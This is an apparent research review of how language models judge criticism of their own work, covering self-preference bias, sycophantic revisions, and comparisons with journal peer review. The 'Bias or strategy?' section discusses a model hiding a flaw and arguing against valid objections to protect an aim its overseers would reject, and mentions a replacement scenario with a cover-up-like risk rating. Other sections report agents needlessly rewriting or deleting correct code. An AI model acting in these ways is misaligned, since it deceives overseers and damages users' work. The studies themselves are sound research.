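*1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's) ÷ (accuracy when the error is the user's)*

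A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors but only 28% of its own has a blind spot of 65%, the relative drop between the two rates. The average blind spot across 14 models without built-in reasoning was 64.5%. These models evidently had the knowledge to fix many of the errors they left uncorrected.

The figure comes from planted errors, many of them trivial. When Tsui took errors that models had really made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%. This suggests that many real mistakes survive because the model can't recognize them, even when they are presented as someone else's. The low rate fits poorly with GPT-5's near-perfect ratings of its own bug fixes, although the models, tasks and measures all differ.

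### Self-preference in rubric grading

*Self-preference bias* is a judge's unjustified tendency to favour its own output over other models'. It can occur even when no one tells the judge who wrote what. It differs from self-attribution bias, which is a difference in how a judge treats the same work when it is presented in two ways.

Pombal, Rei and Martins studied self-preference in a format that closely resembles ruling on a criticism (*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, 2026). The judge gets one criterion at a time, such as "the response contains no commas" or a test that a program must pass, and answers yes or no. Code can check whether the answer is right. The researchers measured how often the judge marked criteria that an output failed as satisfied, then divided the rate for its own output by the rate for unrelated models' output. A ratio of 1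 means no self-preference.

On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.97 for gpt-oss-120b and about 20 for GPT-5. It was 0.83 for Qwen 3 235B, with an error margin that includes 1. On simple formatting instructions, most judges favoured their own work, but only a few of the differences were statistically significant. GPT-5 got 97% of its programming verdicts right overall, so its high ratio may partly reflect how rarely it accepted faulty code from other models.

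The researchers checked whether GPT-5's mistakes are just harder for any judge to spot. They grouped outputs by how often all 12 judges got them wrong, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. However, this controls only for faults that are hard for judges in general. If GPT-5 writes faulty code because it misunderstood the problem, the same misunderstanding may lead it to approve the code, without any preference for itself.

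*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) controls for this better. On questions a judge had answered wrongly, it measures how likely the judge is to prefer its own wrong answer to a better one, then repeats the test with a wrong answer from a different model. A judge that is only confused by the question should prefer both wrong answers to the better one about equally often. Across the paper's reruns of four earlier studies, this confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

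The remainder is real and sometimes large. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama 3.3 70B gave 65.4% of its vote to its own wrong answers, and 23.3 percentage points of that remained after the control. Most of the models are from 2024, and nobody seems to have applied this control to GPT-5's rubric grading.

Judges' ability to recognize their own work may explain part of the remaining preference for it. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.63 between a judge's ability to pick out its own answer and its tendency to prefer that answer when it was worse. Pombal and colleagues also found that the preference was linked to recognition and output length, and more weakly to how predictable the text was to the judge. A correlation can't show that recognition causes the preference. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the obfuscation experiment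 with their control, the preference disappeared in two of three models, leaving little for recognition to explain in those two.

### Faults the model can't see

If confusion explains most apparent self-preference, it could also explain many dismissals of valid criticism. A model that made a mistake because it misunderstood something might reject the correction for the same reason.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives some evidence for this. The researchers had a model damage good answers in small ways, such as changing an instruction to delete inactive user accounts so that it deleted every account. Gemini 3 Flash then tried to improve the answers, with and without feedback. In a separate test, it judged pairs of revisions by a smaller model, only one of which fixed the fault. Gemini picked the right revision 87.7%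 of the time when it had fixed that fault itself without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback.

So a model that misses a fault is also worse at recognising the repair. But it could usually fix a fault it had missed once someone described the problem. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the faults without feedback and 95.6% with feedback that explained the solution, which removed about two thirds of the failures. In a smaller sample, it fixed 92.8% when the feedback only named the problem and 89.7% when it said only that something was wrong. The prompt asked the model to improve the answer, so it had less occasion to dispute the feedback than a model asked to judge criticism of its own work would.

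A model's blind spots can lead it to dismiss valid criticism only if the critic doesn't share them. A critic that is a copy of the model may never raise the objection.

Models can keep making some errors even after good feedback. Jiang and colleagues, whose feedback came from a model with the answer key, looked for causes of the remaining errors and mostly ruled out the ones they tested. Models weren't more resistant when they were more confident in their first answer, when the question concerned a well-known subject, or when the problem needed more steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, which could mean that each has its own blind spots or could be chance. Sampling 25 answers and discarding those that had already failed raised accuracy but didn't eliminate the resistance, so repetition explains only part of it.

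### Advice in a separate field

A generator might also overlook criticism because of where the system puts it, as may have happened with the separate advice field in the Argonne pipeline, but no experiment here changes only the position of the advice. Position can't be the whole explanation, because Jiang and colleagues put the feedback in the prompt, next to the attempts it referred to, and models still failed to use it. There is stronger evidence that the position of the draft matters. Pasting the draft into a new user turn, alongside the objection, would address both problems.

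### What training rewards

Tsui offers the most direct evidence that training matters. He counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "Hold on", in fine-tuning datasets. In five ordinary datasets, the typical example contained none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, the typical example contained 30 in one and 170 in the other.

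Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these reasoning datasets, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after an error shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average across models, without any training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot. This is good evidence that self-correction depends on training data and that newer models do it more. But Khullar and colleagues found self-attribution bias in reasoning models too. Correcting an error in the middle of an answer may be easier than giving a finished answer a lower score.

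A more worrying possibility is that training rewards models for finishing or for looking correct. If a grader can't see a fault, a model that leaves it in place scores as well as one that fixes it, with less work. Tsui similarly argues that human raters prefer polished answers to ones that show a mistake and its correction. Agents that stop too early would also be consistent with this explanation. But none of these studies tested it by changing the reward and measuring whether the model then dismissed more criticism.

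### Bias or strategy?

All of these causes could operate in a model with no stake in the outcome. A model could also dismiss criticism strategically. Suppose it had hidden a flaw in some code because the flaw served an aim its overseers would reject. It would then have a reason to argue against any objection that exposed the flaw, even if it understood that the objection was valid.

The experiments don't show such an aim, and their results can be explained without one. It's hard to see what GPT-5 would gain from leaving ordinary bugs in a software project. The leaked document scenario comes closest to suggesting a motive, because the model faced replacement and its later risk rating of 0 could look like a cover-up. But ratings shift in the same direction in tasks with no threat. Khullar and colleagues conclude that models can fail in ways that resemble collusion without any scheming, so such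 failures aren't decisive evidence of scheming and could still occur if scheming were ruled out.

Bias and strategy should lead a model to dismiss different criticisms. Bias ought to depend on how the work is presented, so it should shrink in a fresh context. It should also affect faults that no one has a reason to protect, such as typos. A strategic model would more likely concede those and resist the one objection that threatened its aim. A fresh context might not help much with a strategic model, since it could recognise its own work or protect the work of another copy. To distinguish bias from strategy, researchers would need to know which valid criticisms a model dismisses as well as how many.

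### Models that are too hard on themselves

In some experiments, models showed no overall preference for their own work or judged it more harshly. In the blind part of the experiment by Chae and colleagues, Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models' selections, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 lower. No overall self-preference remained after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores hardly varied (on each criterion, at least 81% of them fell on two neighbouring values). Khullar and colleagues also had ten models rate the harmfulness of essays they hadn't written, and seven became harsher when the conversation presented the essay as their own.

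Neither result shows a model rejecting its own correct answer, but the chemistry model did so under false criticism, and overly harsh self-review is also a known problem. "Models defend their own work" is therefore too simple as a general rule. These cases are still compatible with self-attribution bias, because a model might overrate its draft while nobody objects and then give in as soon as someone does.

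The reason a model dismisses valid criticism also affects the choice of remedy. Telling a generator to be more self-critical could lower its opinion of good and bad drafts alike, so it would accept more invalid criticism along with the valid. Showing GPT-5 its bug fixes in a fresh context was more useful because its ratings then separated good code from bad more clearly.

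## When is a model right to reject criticism?

A generator should reject an objection when the fault isn't there, and it can sensibly leave a real fault alone when fixing it isn't worth the effort. Its record with valid criticism gives reason to doubt that it can recognise these cases in its own work. There is still a good case for leaving the decision with the generator, because it often has information the critic lacks, critics make mistakes, and acting on mistaken criticism damages good work.

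### What the critic doesn't know

The generator has usually seen the user's full instructions, the approaches it tried and dropped, and the results of its own tests. A critic that sees only the finished draft can mistake a deliberate choice for an error.

Programmers regularly receive criticism they have reason to reject. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied 31,073 comments by CodeRabbit, an AI code reviewer, that had drawn a reply from a developer. The developers rejected 56.3% of them. In 23.7% of the rejections, the developer had knowingly chosen a rougher solution. One comment asked for error handling in a new function, and the developer replied that the prototype deliberately had none. In another 43.3% of the rejections, the reply indicated that the fault didn't exist. For example, CodeRabbit warned that some code might keep loading pages forever,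 but the server already controlled whether there was a next page.

The objection about error handling is valid in the sense used here, because the error handling was missing. The developer's refusal therefore counts as a wrongful dismissal, even though it was probably a good decision. A generator with no wrongful dismissals would put a lot of effort into faults that don't matter.

These percentages are based on what developers said in their replies. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies into categories, and nobody independently checked whether each fault existed, so a developer's mistaken denial of a bug would count against the reviewer. The sample also leaves out about 300,000 comments that got no reply. Over 25 months, the share of rejections attributed to an invalid comment fell by about 7.5 percentage points, while the share involving the developer's intentions and preferences grew. If critics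 keep getting more accurate, knowing the reasons behind a draft should matter more in the disputes that remain.

### What obedience costs

Coding agents often change correct work when someone implies that it needs fixing. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five code changes that were already correct. Over 25 runs each, Claude Haiku 4.5 edited the code in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 edited it in 80% and deleted the new feature in the other 20%. When the agents had an external checker, which found nothing to fix, they left the code alone in all 75 runs.

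Explicit complaints have a similar effect. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested Gemini models on mistaken and valid criticism and found that, during longer coding sessions, the agents edited files after 56–80% of mistaken complaints. In one case, the code passed all 153 tests, but the user complained without naming a failing case, and the agent rewrote the code and broke three tests. Most unnecessary edits did less harm. Gemini 3.8 Flash made them after 80% of mistaken complaints on one benchmark, but broke a working requirement in only 5% of cases.

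In Bui's tests, a bare complaint also made models doubt their judgment without helping them find a fault. Bui asked the models how confident they were that a piece of code met each of its requirements, before and after the complaint. Their confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement, and the strongest models' confidence fell more for the requirements it did meet.

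*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compares a model with an ideal Bayesian reasoner, which would change its confidence exactly as much as the evidence warrants. The researchers hid the model's earlier answer to remove its bias towards that choice. Opposing advice then shifted the model's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice shifted it by nearly the right amount. So a model that judges criticism in a fresh context, where it no longer favours its own draft, may defer too much to the critic.

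### How a stubborn generator hides a bad critic

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (September 2026) tested different reviewers on solutions written by the same model. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 100 olympiad mathematics problems and got 52 right. The experiment then compared four conditions on those 100 solutions: no review, review by Flash-Lite itself, review by gpt-oss-20b (a mid-sized OpenAI model), and review by Llama 3.1 8B (a small model that can solve almost none of these problems). Reviewers saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. When a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite read the critique and revised the solution once.

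| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers damaged | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52 |
| Flash-Lite (self-review) | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 9 | 3 | 58 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 12 | 0 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 (0%) | 0 | 0 | 52 |

Only the gain from gpt-oss-20b over no review is statistically significant. The difference in final accuracy between gpt-oss-20b and self-review could be chance, but the difference in how many right answers they rejected almost certainly isn't.

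Flash-Lite kept its correct answer after 15 of the 18 mistaken rejections in self-review. After the other three, it complied and changed a correct answer to a wrong one. In one of these, the reviewer cited the nine-point circle, a theorem about triangles, to argue that a correct count of 17 circles was too high, and Flash-Lite changed the answer to 7.

This tendency to return the same answer, which the paper calls *revision inertia*, makes a bad critic look safe. Only 3 of the 59 rejections in self-review damaged an answer. If Flash-Lite had switched to a wrong answer after all 18 mistaken rejections, it would have finished with 43 right answers, nine fewer than with no review. A developer who looked only at the low damage rate might decide that the critic was fine and that the generator revised too rarely, and switch to a generator that revises more readily. More of the critic's mistakes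 would then reach the final answers.

Flash-Lite may have shown more than "inertia," however. It changed its answer in 32 of the 41 cases where the critic rejected a wrong answer (78%), but in only 3 of the 18 where the critic rejected a right one (17%). A generator that merely resisted change would have shown similar rates for both. This is some of the best evidence for letting a generator decide whether to accept criticism, although it doesn't prove that Flash-Lite weighed the critiques. A model that solves a problem again from scratch will tend to repeat a right answer and vary a wrong one, whatever the critic wrote. Also, 23 of those 32 changes produced another wrong answer.

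The study is a small pilot, with one generator, one round of revision and only three damaged answers. Because of a provider's rate limit, reviewers saw only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some of the mistaken rejections may be objections to steps the reviewer couldn't see. However, gpt-oss-20b had the same restriction and made only one mistaken rejection. Even with the shorter input, 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable and counted as acceptances, which lowers its detection rate and may also make its 2% rate of mistaken rejections too low.

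### Yielding to pressure and updating on evidence

Developers try to train away *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. But a model trained to resist mistaken criticism may also resist valid criticism.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured the two responses separately. In *unsupported yielding*, a model abandons a right answer after pushback that contains no new information. The researchers' version was to suggest a wrong answer and ask "Are you sure?" In *rational updating*, a model corrects a wrong answer after it receives relevant evidence, such as a passage from Wikipedia. The yielding rate is a share of the answers that were right at first, and the updating rate is a share of those that were wrong. These are the averages over four datasets before any extra training:

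| Model | Yielded to pressure | Updated on a reference note | Updated when the note was the user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Qwen3 yielded far less than the others but updated almost as often, so a model can yield less without updating much less. All four models updated less when the same note began with "I think", which suggests that a valid criticism may fail just because it looks like someone's opinion.

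The team then fine-tuned each model to prefer keeping a right answer under pressure. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. In 9 of those 12, it also weakened updating for at least one of the two ways of presenting the note. The worst case, which would have looked like a success to someone measuring only sycophancy, was Llama 3.1 on a fact-checking dataset, where yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points and updating on a reference note fell by 53.7.

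The trade-off was sometimes small or absent. Some of the nine losses were only a point or two, and on a trivia dataset Llama 3.1 yielded 41.9 points less and updated about 10 points more. With Qwen3, the training instead increased yielding on all four datasets. Training on both goals together helped, but still failed to improve both behaviours in 7 of the 16 combinations. One reason may be that the two behaviours rely on many of the same neurons. On one dataset, 32 to 45 of the 50 neurons that contributed most to yielding were also among the top 50 for updating.

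Having too little space to reason may account for part of the trade-off. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged small models on multiple-choice questions with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how long the reply could be. With at most 96 tokens (well under a hundred words), Qwen3 4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Lee also found a signal inside the models that predicted both kinds of change when replies were short. When replies were long, the signal for correcting wrong answers no longer helped predict which right answers a model would abandon. A system that asks for a quick accept-or-reject verdict may therefore get worse judgments than the model could give in a longer reply.

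Lee's results also show that a model's stated verdict on criticism may not match what it does with its answer. With long replies, another model, OLMo 2 7B, began 80% of them by conceding to the user but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. Counting stated concessions would greatly overstate how often that model acted on criticism.

Both studies used models with at most 8 billion parameters. Neither included detailed but wrong arguments, which real critics do produce, as Flash-Lite did about the circles. The reference notes in Ma and colleagues' study always supported the right answer, so a model that believed every note could score perfectly on updating.

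### Holding firm and accepting correction are different abilities

When told that it was wrong, the chemistry model in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* corrected few of its wrong answers and abandoned 22–32% of its right ones. A neutral request to review the answer made it abandon only 3–6% of its right answers, so the harm came from the negative verdict and not from looking again. The problem grew as the model got better at chemistry. Being told it was wrong lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points after the first stage of training and by 9.2 points after the last. The team suspects that the model saw too few examples of when and how to revise. This is one small model on one task, but it shows that training for accuracy alone won't necessarily teach a model to handle criticism.

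Models that correct their wrong answers equally often when contradicted can differ widely in how often they abandon right ones. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) compared ten larger models on puzzles about computer-generated images, such as whether a stack of blocks will tip over. After each model answered, a user contradicted it without giving any support. The figures here subtract the changes that occurred with no contradiction. GPT-5.6 Sol and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, each corrected about 58% of their wrong answers, but GPT-5.6 Sol abandoned 37.9% of its right answers and Inkling abandoned 72.8%.

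The paper emphasises a different pair of models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6. Both kept most of their right answers, abandoning 6.2% and 10.8% respectively, but Grok corrected 28.0% of its wrong answers and Gemini only 15.4%. This contrast is less certain because it depends on subtracting the rate at which each model corrects wrong answers when nobody contradicts it. That rate was about 22% for Gemini, and without the subtraction Gemini corrected more wrong answers than Grok (37.5% against 31.3%). Across all ten models, those that correct more wrong answers also tend to abandon more right ones, so the two abilities are distinct but not independent.

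Training can further separate good changes to an answer from bad ones. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had models answer science questions, gave them feedback that opposed, questioned or supported the answer without revealing the solution, and let them answer again. But rewarding only the final answer increased both kinds of change in the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. Corrections rose from 2.8% to 3.9% of all questions, and abandoned right answers rose from 2.7% to 3.7%.

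A reward of this kind can't distinguish a model that fixed its mistake from one that was right all along. The researchers therefore rewarded the change itself:

- +1 for correcting a wrong answer
- +0.6 for keeping a right one
- −0.1 for staying wrong
- −1 for abandoning a right answer

With this reward, and extra weight on the second response, the share of questions on which the models corrected a wrong answer rose to 8.1%, and the share on which they abandoned a right one fell to 1.7%. Adding a module that consolidated the final answer raised these shares to 13.5% and 4.6%. Because the feedback contained no scientific argument, the models learned when to trust their own rechecking but may not have learned to judge a critic's reasoning.

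### Measuring whether a generator can tell the difference

The share of criticism a generator accepts is, by itself, weak evidence of how well it judges criticism. Suppose a critic raises 100 objections, of which 50 are valid. One generator accepts 45 valid and 5 invalid objections, and another accepts 25 of each. Both accept half, but the first judges 90 objections correctly and the second only 50, which is no better than chance. If only 10 of the 100 objections were valid, a generator that rejected 90 of them could be right about every one.

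A better measure is *balanced accuracy*, which Bui uses to score revisions:

*balanced accuracy = (share of invalid criticisms resisted + share of valid criticisms acted on) ÷ 2*

The first generator scores 0.9 and the second 0.5. A generator that accepts every criticism would also score 0.5, as would one that rejects every criticism. Bui applies the measure to the resulting work, so a valid criticism counts only if the fault is gone afterwards, and an invalid one counts as resisted if the work still meets the requirement. The average treats both errors as equally bad, but Bui also gives a version that weights them separately.

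A rough version of this measure, based only on whether the answer changed, gives Flash-Lite 0.81 in the self-review experiment. The pipeline in *Precise but Uncoupled*, which resisted most false alarms, scores about 0.57, and the shared discussion scores about 0.64. The problems and critics differed, so the exact gaps don't mean much. Uptake was much lower in the pipeline than in the discussion, but their scores are closer because neither system was very good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

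Telling a model to stand its ground doesn't fix this. Bui tested increasingly insistent prompts on a set of hard questions where half the hints challenged a correct answer and half pointed out a real mistake. As the prompts became firmer, the models rejected more of the mistaken hints but also more of the valid ones.

Bui's alternative leaves the decision with the generator but has it write down its main claims, its evidence and its confidence before it reads the criticism. When it uses this record, the generator must ask for details if the criticism is vague and check the criticism if it is specific. In a test on finished reports and calculations, mistaken criticism led the models to spoil 41 of 75 good drafts without the record and 9 of 75 with it. With the record, they still fixed 23 of 25 flawed drafts after valid criticism, compared with 24 without it. When the models wrote the same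 record after reading the criticism, they spoiled 34 good drafts, so most of the benefit depends on writing it first.

Writing down a view early can also make a model stick to a mistake. In a finance test, smaller models often started with a wrong calculation and kept it despite a helpful hint. Models that overrate their own drafts are presumably prone to this. The tests covered only Gemini models, and the mistaken criticism was usually a brief objection with no failing case, which is easier to resist than a detailed argument.

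To calculate balanced accuracy, researchers need to know which criticisms were valid. In one of Bui's coding tests, a reviewer claimed that a finished program failed a single requirement, and a hidden test checked whether the reviewer was right. When Gemini 3.8 Flash recorded its claims first, the share of working requirements it broke after mistaken complaints fell from 16.7% to zero, and the share of programs that eventually passed rose from 13.5% to 24.5%. Without such a test, a person or another model has to judge whether each criticism is valid.

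## What happens when human authors judge criticism of their own work?

The author of a scientific paper usually knows the work better than its reviewers do, but also has a reason to defend it. Most journals therefore let the author dispute any objection and leave the decision to an editor. Under this arrangement, authors change their papers in response to roughly four out of five comments, and most still revise when a journal gives up the power to require changes. Their opinions of the criticism are less trustworthy, because they strongly favour reviewers who liked the paper.

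### How a journal revision works

A journal editor sends a submitted paper to two or three expert reviewers, who comment on it and recommend whether to publish it. The editor then accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. An author who revises sends back a new version with a letter to the reviewers. *Manuscript preparation guide for Radiological Physics and Technology* (2024), which covers one medical physics journal, requires the author to copy every comment into the letter and explain under each one how the manuscript changed. An author who rejects a requested change must give a logical rebuttal. The editor then makes a decision on the new version, sometimes after asking the reviewers again.

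Suppose a reviewer complains that a paper claims one thing causes another when the data show only an association. The author can soften the wording or argue that the study's design supports the causal claim. An author who argues is only proposing to dismiss the criticism, and the editor can then dismiss it by accepting the paper with the wording unchanged. In the terms used here for AI systems, the author is the generator, the reviewers are the critics and the editor is the adjudicator.

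The letter requires more than the compulsory acknowledgement that backfired in the Argonne pipeline, though the two look a bit alike. The executor in that experiment only had to restate the objection, whereas an author has to say what changed or why nothing did, and the editor can reject the paper if the answer is evasive. The guide also treats a reviewer's misunderstanding as a sign that the text needs clarifying, so even an invalid criticism can improve a paper.

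### What authors change and what they refuse

Stephen (2021), in *Peer reviewers equally critique theory, method, and writing*, traced reviewers' comments on 40 published papers from two health and psychology journals and a journal about peer review. Excluding praise, reviewers made 1,320 comments, and authors reported changing their manuscripts in response to 1,080 (81.8%). They gave reasons for 78.2% of their 240 refusals and no reason for the other 52 or so, about 4% of all the comments.

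The rate varied a lot with the subject of the comment:

| Subject of the comment | Comments | Led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical reporting | 28 | 100% |
| Wording | 113 | 93.8% |
| Missing background information | 43 | 79.1% |
| Problems with the methodology | 31 | 51.6% |
| Suggested literature | 69 | 44.9% |
| Different or additional analyses | 43 | 37.2% |

Authors mostly made the changes that took little work and more often refused those that took a lot. *ARIES* (2023), which links reviewers' comments to the edits that followed, shows a similar pattern in a sample of 182 comments. Authors were least likely to act on requests to compare their method with a new baseline, add a component to it or apply it to another dataset. They were most likely to act on requests to define a term or discuss related work.

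This doesn't make the refusals wrong. An author can't recruit different participants once a study is over, so admitting the limitation may be the best available response. In Stephen's study, authors made changes in 36 of the 37 cases where a reviewer asked them to discuss limitations.

All 40 papers appeared in a journal, so the editors at least tacitly accepted all 240 refusals, including the 52 or so given without reasons. The sample excludes authors who refused too much and were rejected, so 81.8% probably overstates how compliant authors are in general. Stephen also did all the coding alone. He didn't judge whether the comments were valid or whether the changes removed the fault, so the figure measures only how often these authors acted on comments.

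It's less clear how much the papers improved. Stephen compared how often each word appeared before and after review, and 95% of the papers scored at least 0.9 out of 1 for similarity. But replacing "causes" with "is associated with" would barely change this score, and that could be the most important correction in a paper. Stephen also summarises older studies that rated quality directly. Goodman and colleagues (1994) found a modest improvement in medical manuscripts. Carneiro and colleagues (2020) found a marginal improvement in how well biology papers reported their methods and results, and 27% of the papers got worse.

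Nobody seems to have counted how often editors overrule an author's refusal, or how many of the criticisms that authors successfully argue against were valid. There is therefore no good human rate of wrongly dismissed criticism to compare with the AI experiments.

### Who has the last word?

Some venues have taken the final decision away from the editor.

| Venue | Who decides whether a refusal stands? | What can happen if the author refuses? |
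|---|---|---|
| Traditional journal | The editor | The editor rejects the paper |
| eLife, since 2023 | The author | The paper stays published next to the reviews and a rating |
| F1000Research | Each reviewer, by approving the paper or not | The paper stays published but may not pass peer review |
| Conference with rebuttals | An area chair, after the reviewers reconsider their scores | The conference rejects the paper |

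eLife, a life sciences journal, now publishes every paper it reviews. eLife lets authors declare a paper final at any time after review, whether or not they have revised it. Editors still choose which submissions to review, and they chose about 35% in 2025 according to eLife's *Scientific Publishing*. They therefore still act as gatekeepers, but only before the reviewers have raised any criticism.

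Nearly all authors revise anyway. Adamson's *The eLife Model* followed 2,051 papers to their final version, and only 74 (3.6%) were never revised. eLife's editors and reviewers rate the evidence in each version on a six-step scale from "inadequate" to "exceptional". The rating rose for 43.8% of the papers, stayed the same for 53.7% and fell for 2.4%. About three quarters of the papers that started below "solid" reached it.

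For the other quarter, about 130 papers, the editors and reviewers still considered the evidence incomplete or inadequate at the end of the process. A traditional editor could have rejected these papers or insisted on more work. The ratings can't show whether that would have been better, because the people who asked for the changes also rated the result.

The analysis leaves out 516 papers that had no final version by the end of 2025. If their authors gave up instead of answering the reviewers, the full picture is worse. An earlier analysis of the same group of papers offers some reassurance. Adamson and Collings, in *Investigating Changes in Common Vocabulary Terms in eLife Assessments Across Versions*, covered 1,291 papers that were final by the end of 2024, and the evidence rating had risen for 39.4% of them. Subtracting these from the later totals leaves 760 slower papers, of which about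 51% improved and only 3% went unrevised. Slow authors don't seem to be the ones who refuse to revise. (Both analyses come from eLife's own staff.)

These figures don't show what authors would do if refusing had no consequences. Clarivate, which produces the journal impact factor, also runs the Web of Science index, which many funders and institutions rely on. eLife announced in late 2024 that it would send the index only papers with evidence rated "solid" or better, about 93% of the total. Retraction Watch's *eLife won’t get an impact factor, says Clarivate* (2024) quotes the company as accepting the content it considers "validated by peer review". An author who leaves a paper rated "incomplete" now loses its place in the index, so Clarivate has in effect restored a pass mark.

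At F1000Research, where publication also comes before review, the critics decide whether the author has addressed their criticism. According to F1000Research's *How To Publish*, a paper passes once it has two "Approved" verdicts, or one "Approved" and two "Approved with Reservations". F1000Research's *Open peer review* explains that a paper marked "Not approved" stays online and that the author can publish a new version. The author answers each reviewer point by point, and the reviewers may then change their verdicts. F1000's *Peer review* adds that every version and every report remains public. This prevents authors from quietly dismissing valid criticism, but an author whose reviewer is mistaken has to persuade that reviewer or convince other reviewers.

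Computer science conferences often let authors reply to their reviews in a *rebuttal*. Reviewers can then change their scores, and a more senior reviewer, the *area chair*, weighs the discussion and recommends a decision. In the 2025 round of ICLR, a machine learning conference, reviewers raised their score in 23% of 46,353 reviews and lowered it in 1.4%, according to the data in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025). In the 2022 round, reviewers changed only 2.82% of their reviews when authors sent no rebuttal, according to *What makes a successful rebuttal in computer science conferences?* (2023). Replying therefore probably helps, although authors may be less likely to reply when their paper has little chance of acceptance.

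Author rebuttals can have little effect on acceptance decisions. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (2023) cites an analysis of ACL 2018, a language processing conference, where 13% of scores changed after rebuttals but the rebuttals probably affected acceptance for only 6.6% of papers. A reviewer who reads a rebuttal is also judging criticism of their own work, the review. The scores can't show whether reviewers were too stubborn or the rebuttals were unconvincing, and the figures don't cover how area chairs ruled on particular objections.

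### How authors rate their reviewers

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* also cites a survey at a 2015 programming languages conference, in which only 41% of authors agreed that their reviewers had enough expertise. Many of the reviewers may have lacked expertise, or authors may be poor judges of people who criticise them.

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people to rate the quality of reviews at NeurIPS 2022, a machine learning conference, on a seven-point scale. The raters were the papers' own authors, fellow reviewers, the meta-reviewers who oversaw the process, and outsiders with relevant expertise. Authors gave higher ratings to favorable reviews of their own papers, while the other groups showed no strong trend of this kind.

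Negative reviews might be worse than positive ones, so the researchers compared pairs of reviews that the same author had rated for the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review was at most 1.5 times as long as the shorter one, and non-authors' average ratings of the two reviews were within one point of each other. Across 418 pairs, authors preferred the favourable review 82% of the time (counting ties as half) and rated it 1.4 points higher on average.

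This comparison wasn't randomised, so bias may not explain the whole gap. The matching allows some real difference in quality, but even if every favourable review had been a full point better, a gap of 0.4 would remain. A better explanation is that authors know their own papers better than outsiders do. A reviewer may recommend rejection because they misread a proof, and an outsider may not notice the mistake. This could explain part of the gap, but authors also rated the favourable reviews about a point higher, on five-point scales, for covering the required aspects and being constructive, where inside knowledge should matter less. Authors had no strategic reason to distort their ratings, because the ratings had no consequences for anyone's paper.

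The authors rated whole reviews, so the study can't show how often they would dismiss a particular valid criticism. It does suggest they would start with a lower opinion of the critics who most threaten their paper.

Giving the decision to a neutral person removes this bias but leaves others. In the randomised part of the study, Goldberg and colleagues padded ten reviews from an average of 268 words to 755, for example by repeating the summary or pasting in the paper's abstract. Each of 458 reviewers and meta-reviewers, none of whom had handled the paper, rated either the original or the padded version of one review. The padded versions scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. An editor could presumably also take a criticism more seriously because it came in a longer review. The neutral raters often disagreed with each other too.

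### Training a critic on authors' replies

*GOODPOINT* (Mun, Jung and colleagues, 2026) used authors' judgments to train an AI critic. The researchers had GPT-4.1 split the reviews of about 19,000 ICLR submissions into separate comments, each matched with the author's reply. A comment counted as valid if the author agreed with it, and as actionable if the author promised a revision or deferred the matter to future work. They fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, on comments that met both conditions, then trained it to prefer valid comments to invalid ones and good comments to deliberately worsened copies.

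Thirteen researchers judged the resulting comments on their own papers. They agreed with 58.1% of the trained model's comments and 41.5% of the original model's, but with only about 60 comments per model, this difference isn't statistically significant. The improvements in specificity and helpfulness were statistically significant. The researchers agreed with 72.3% of the comments from Gemini 3 Flash, a larger model without this training.

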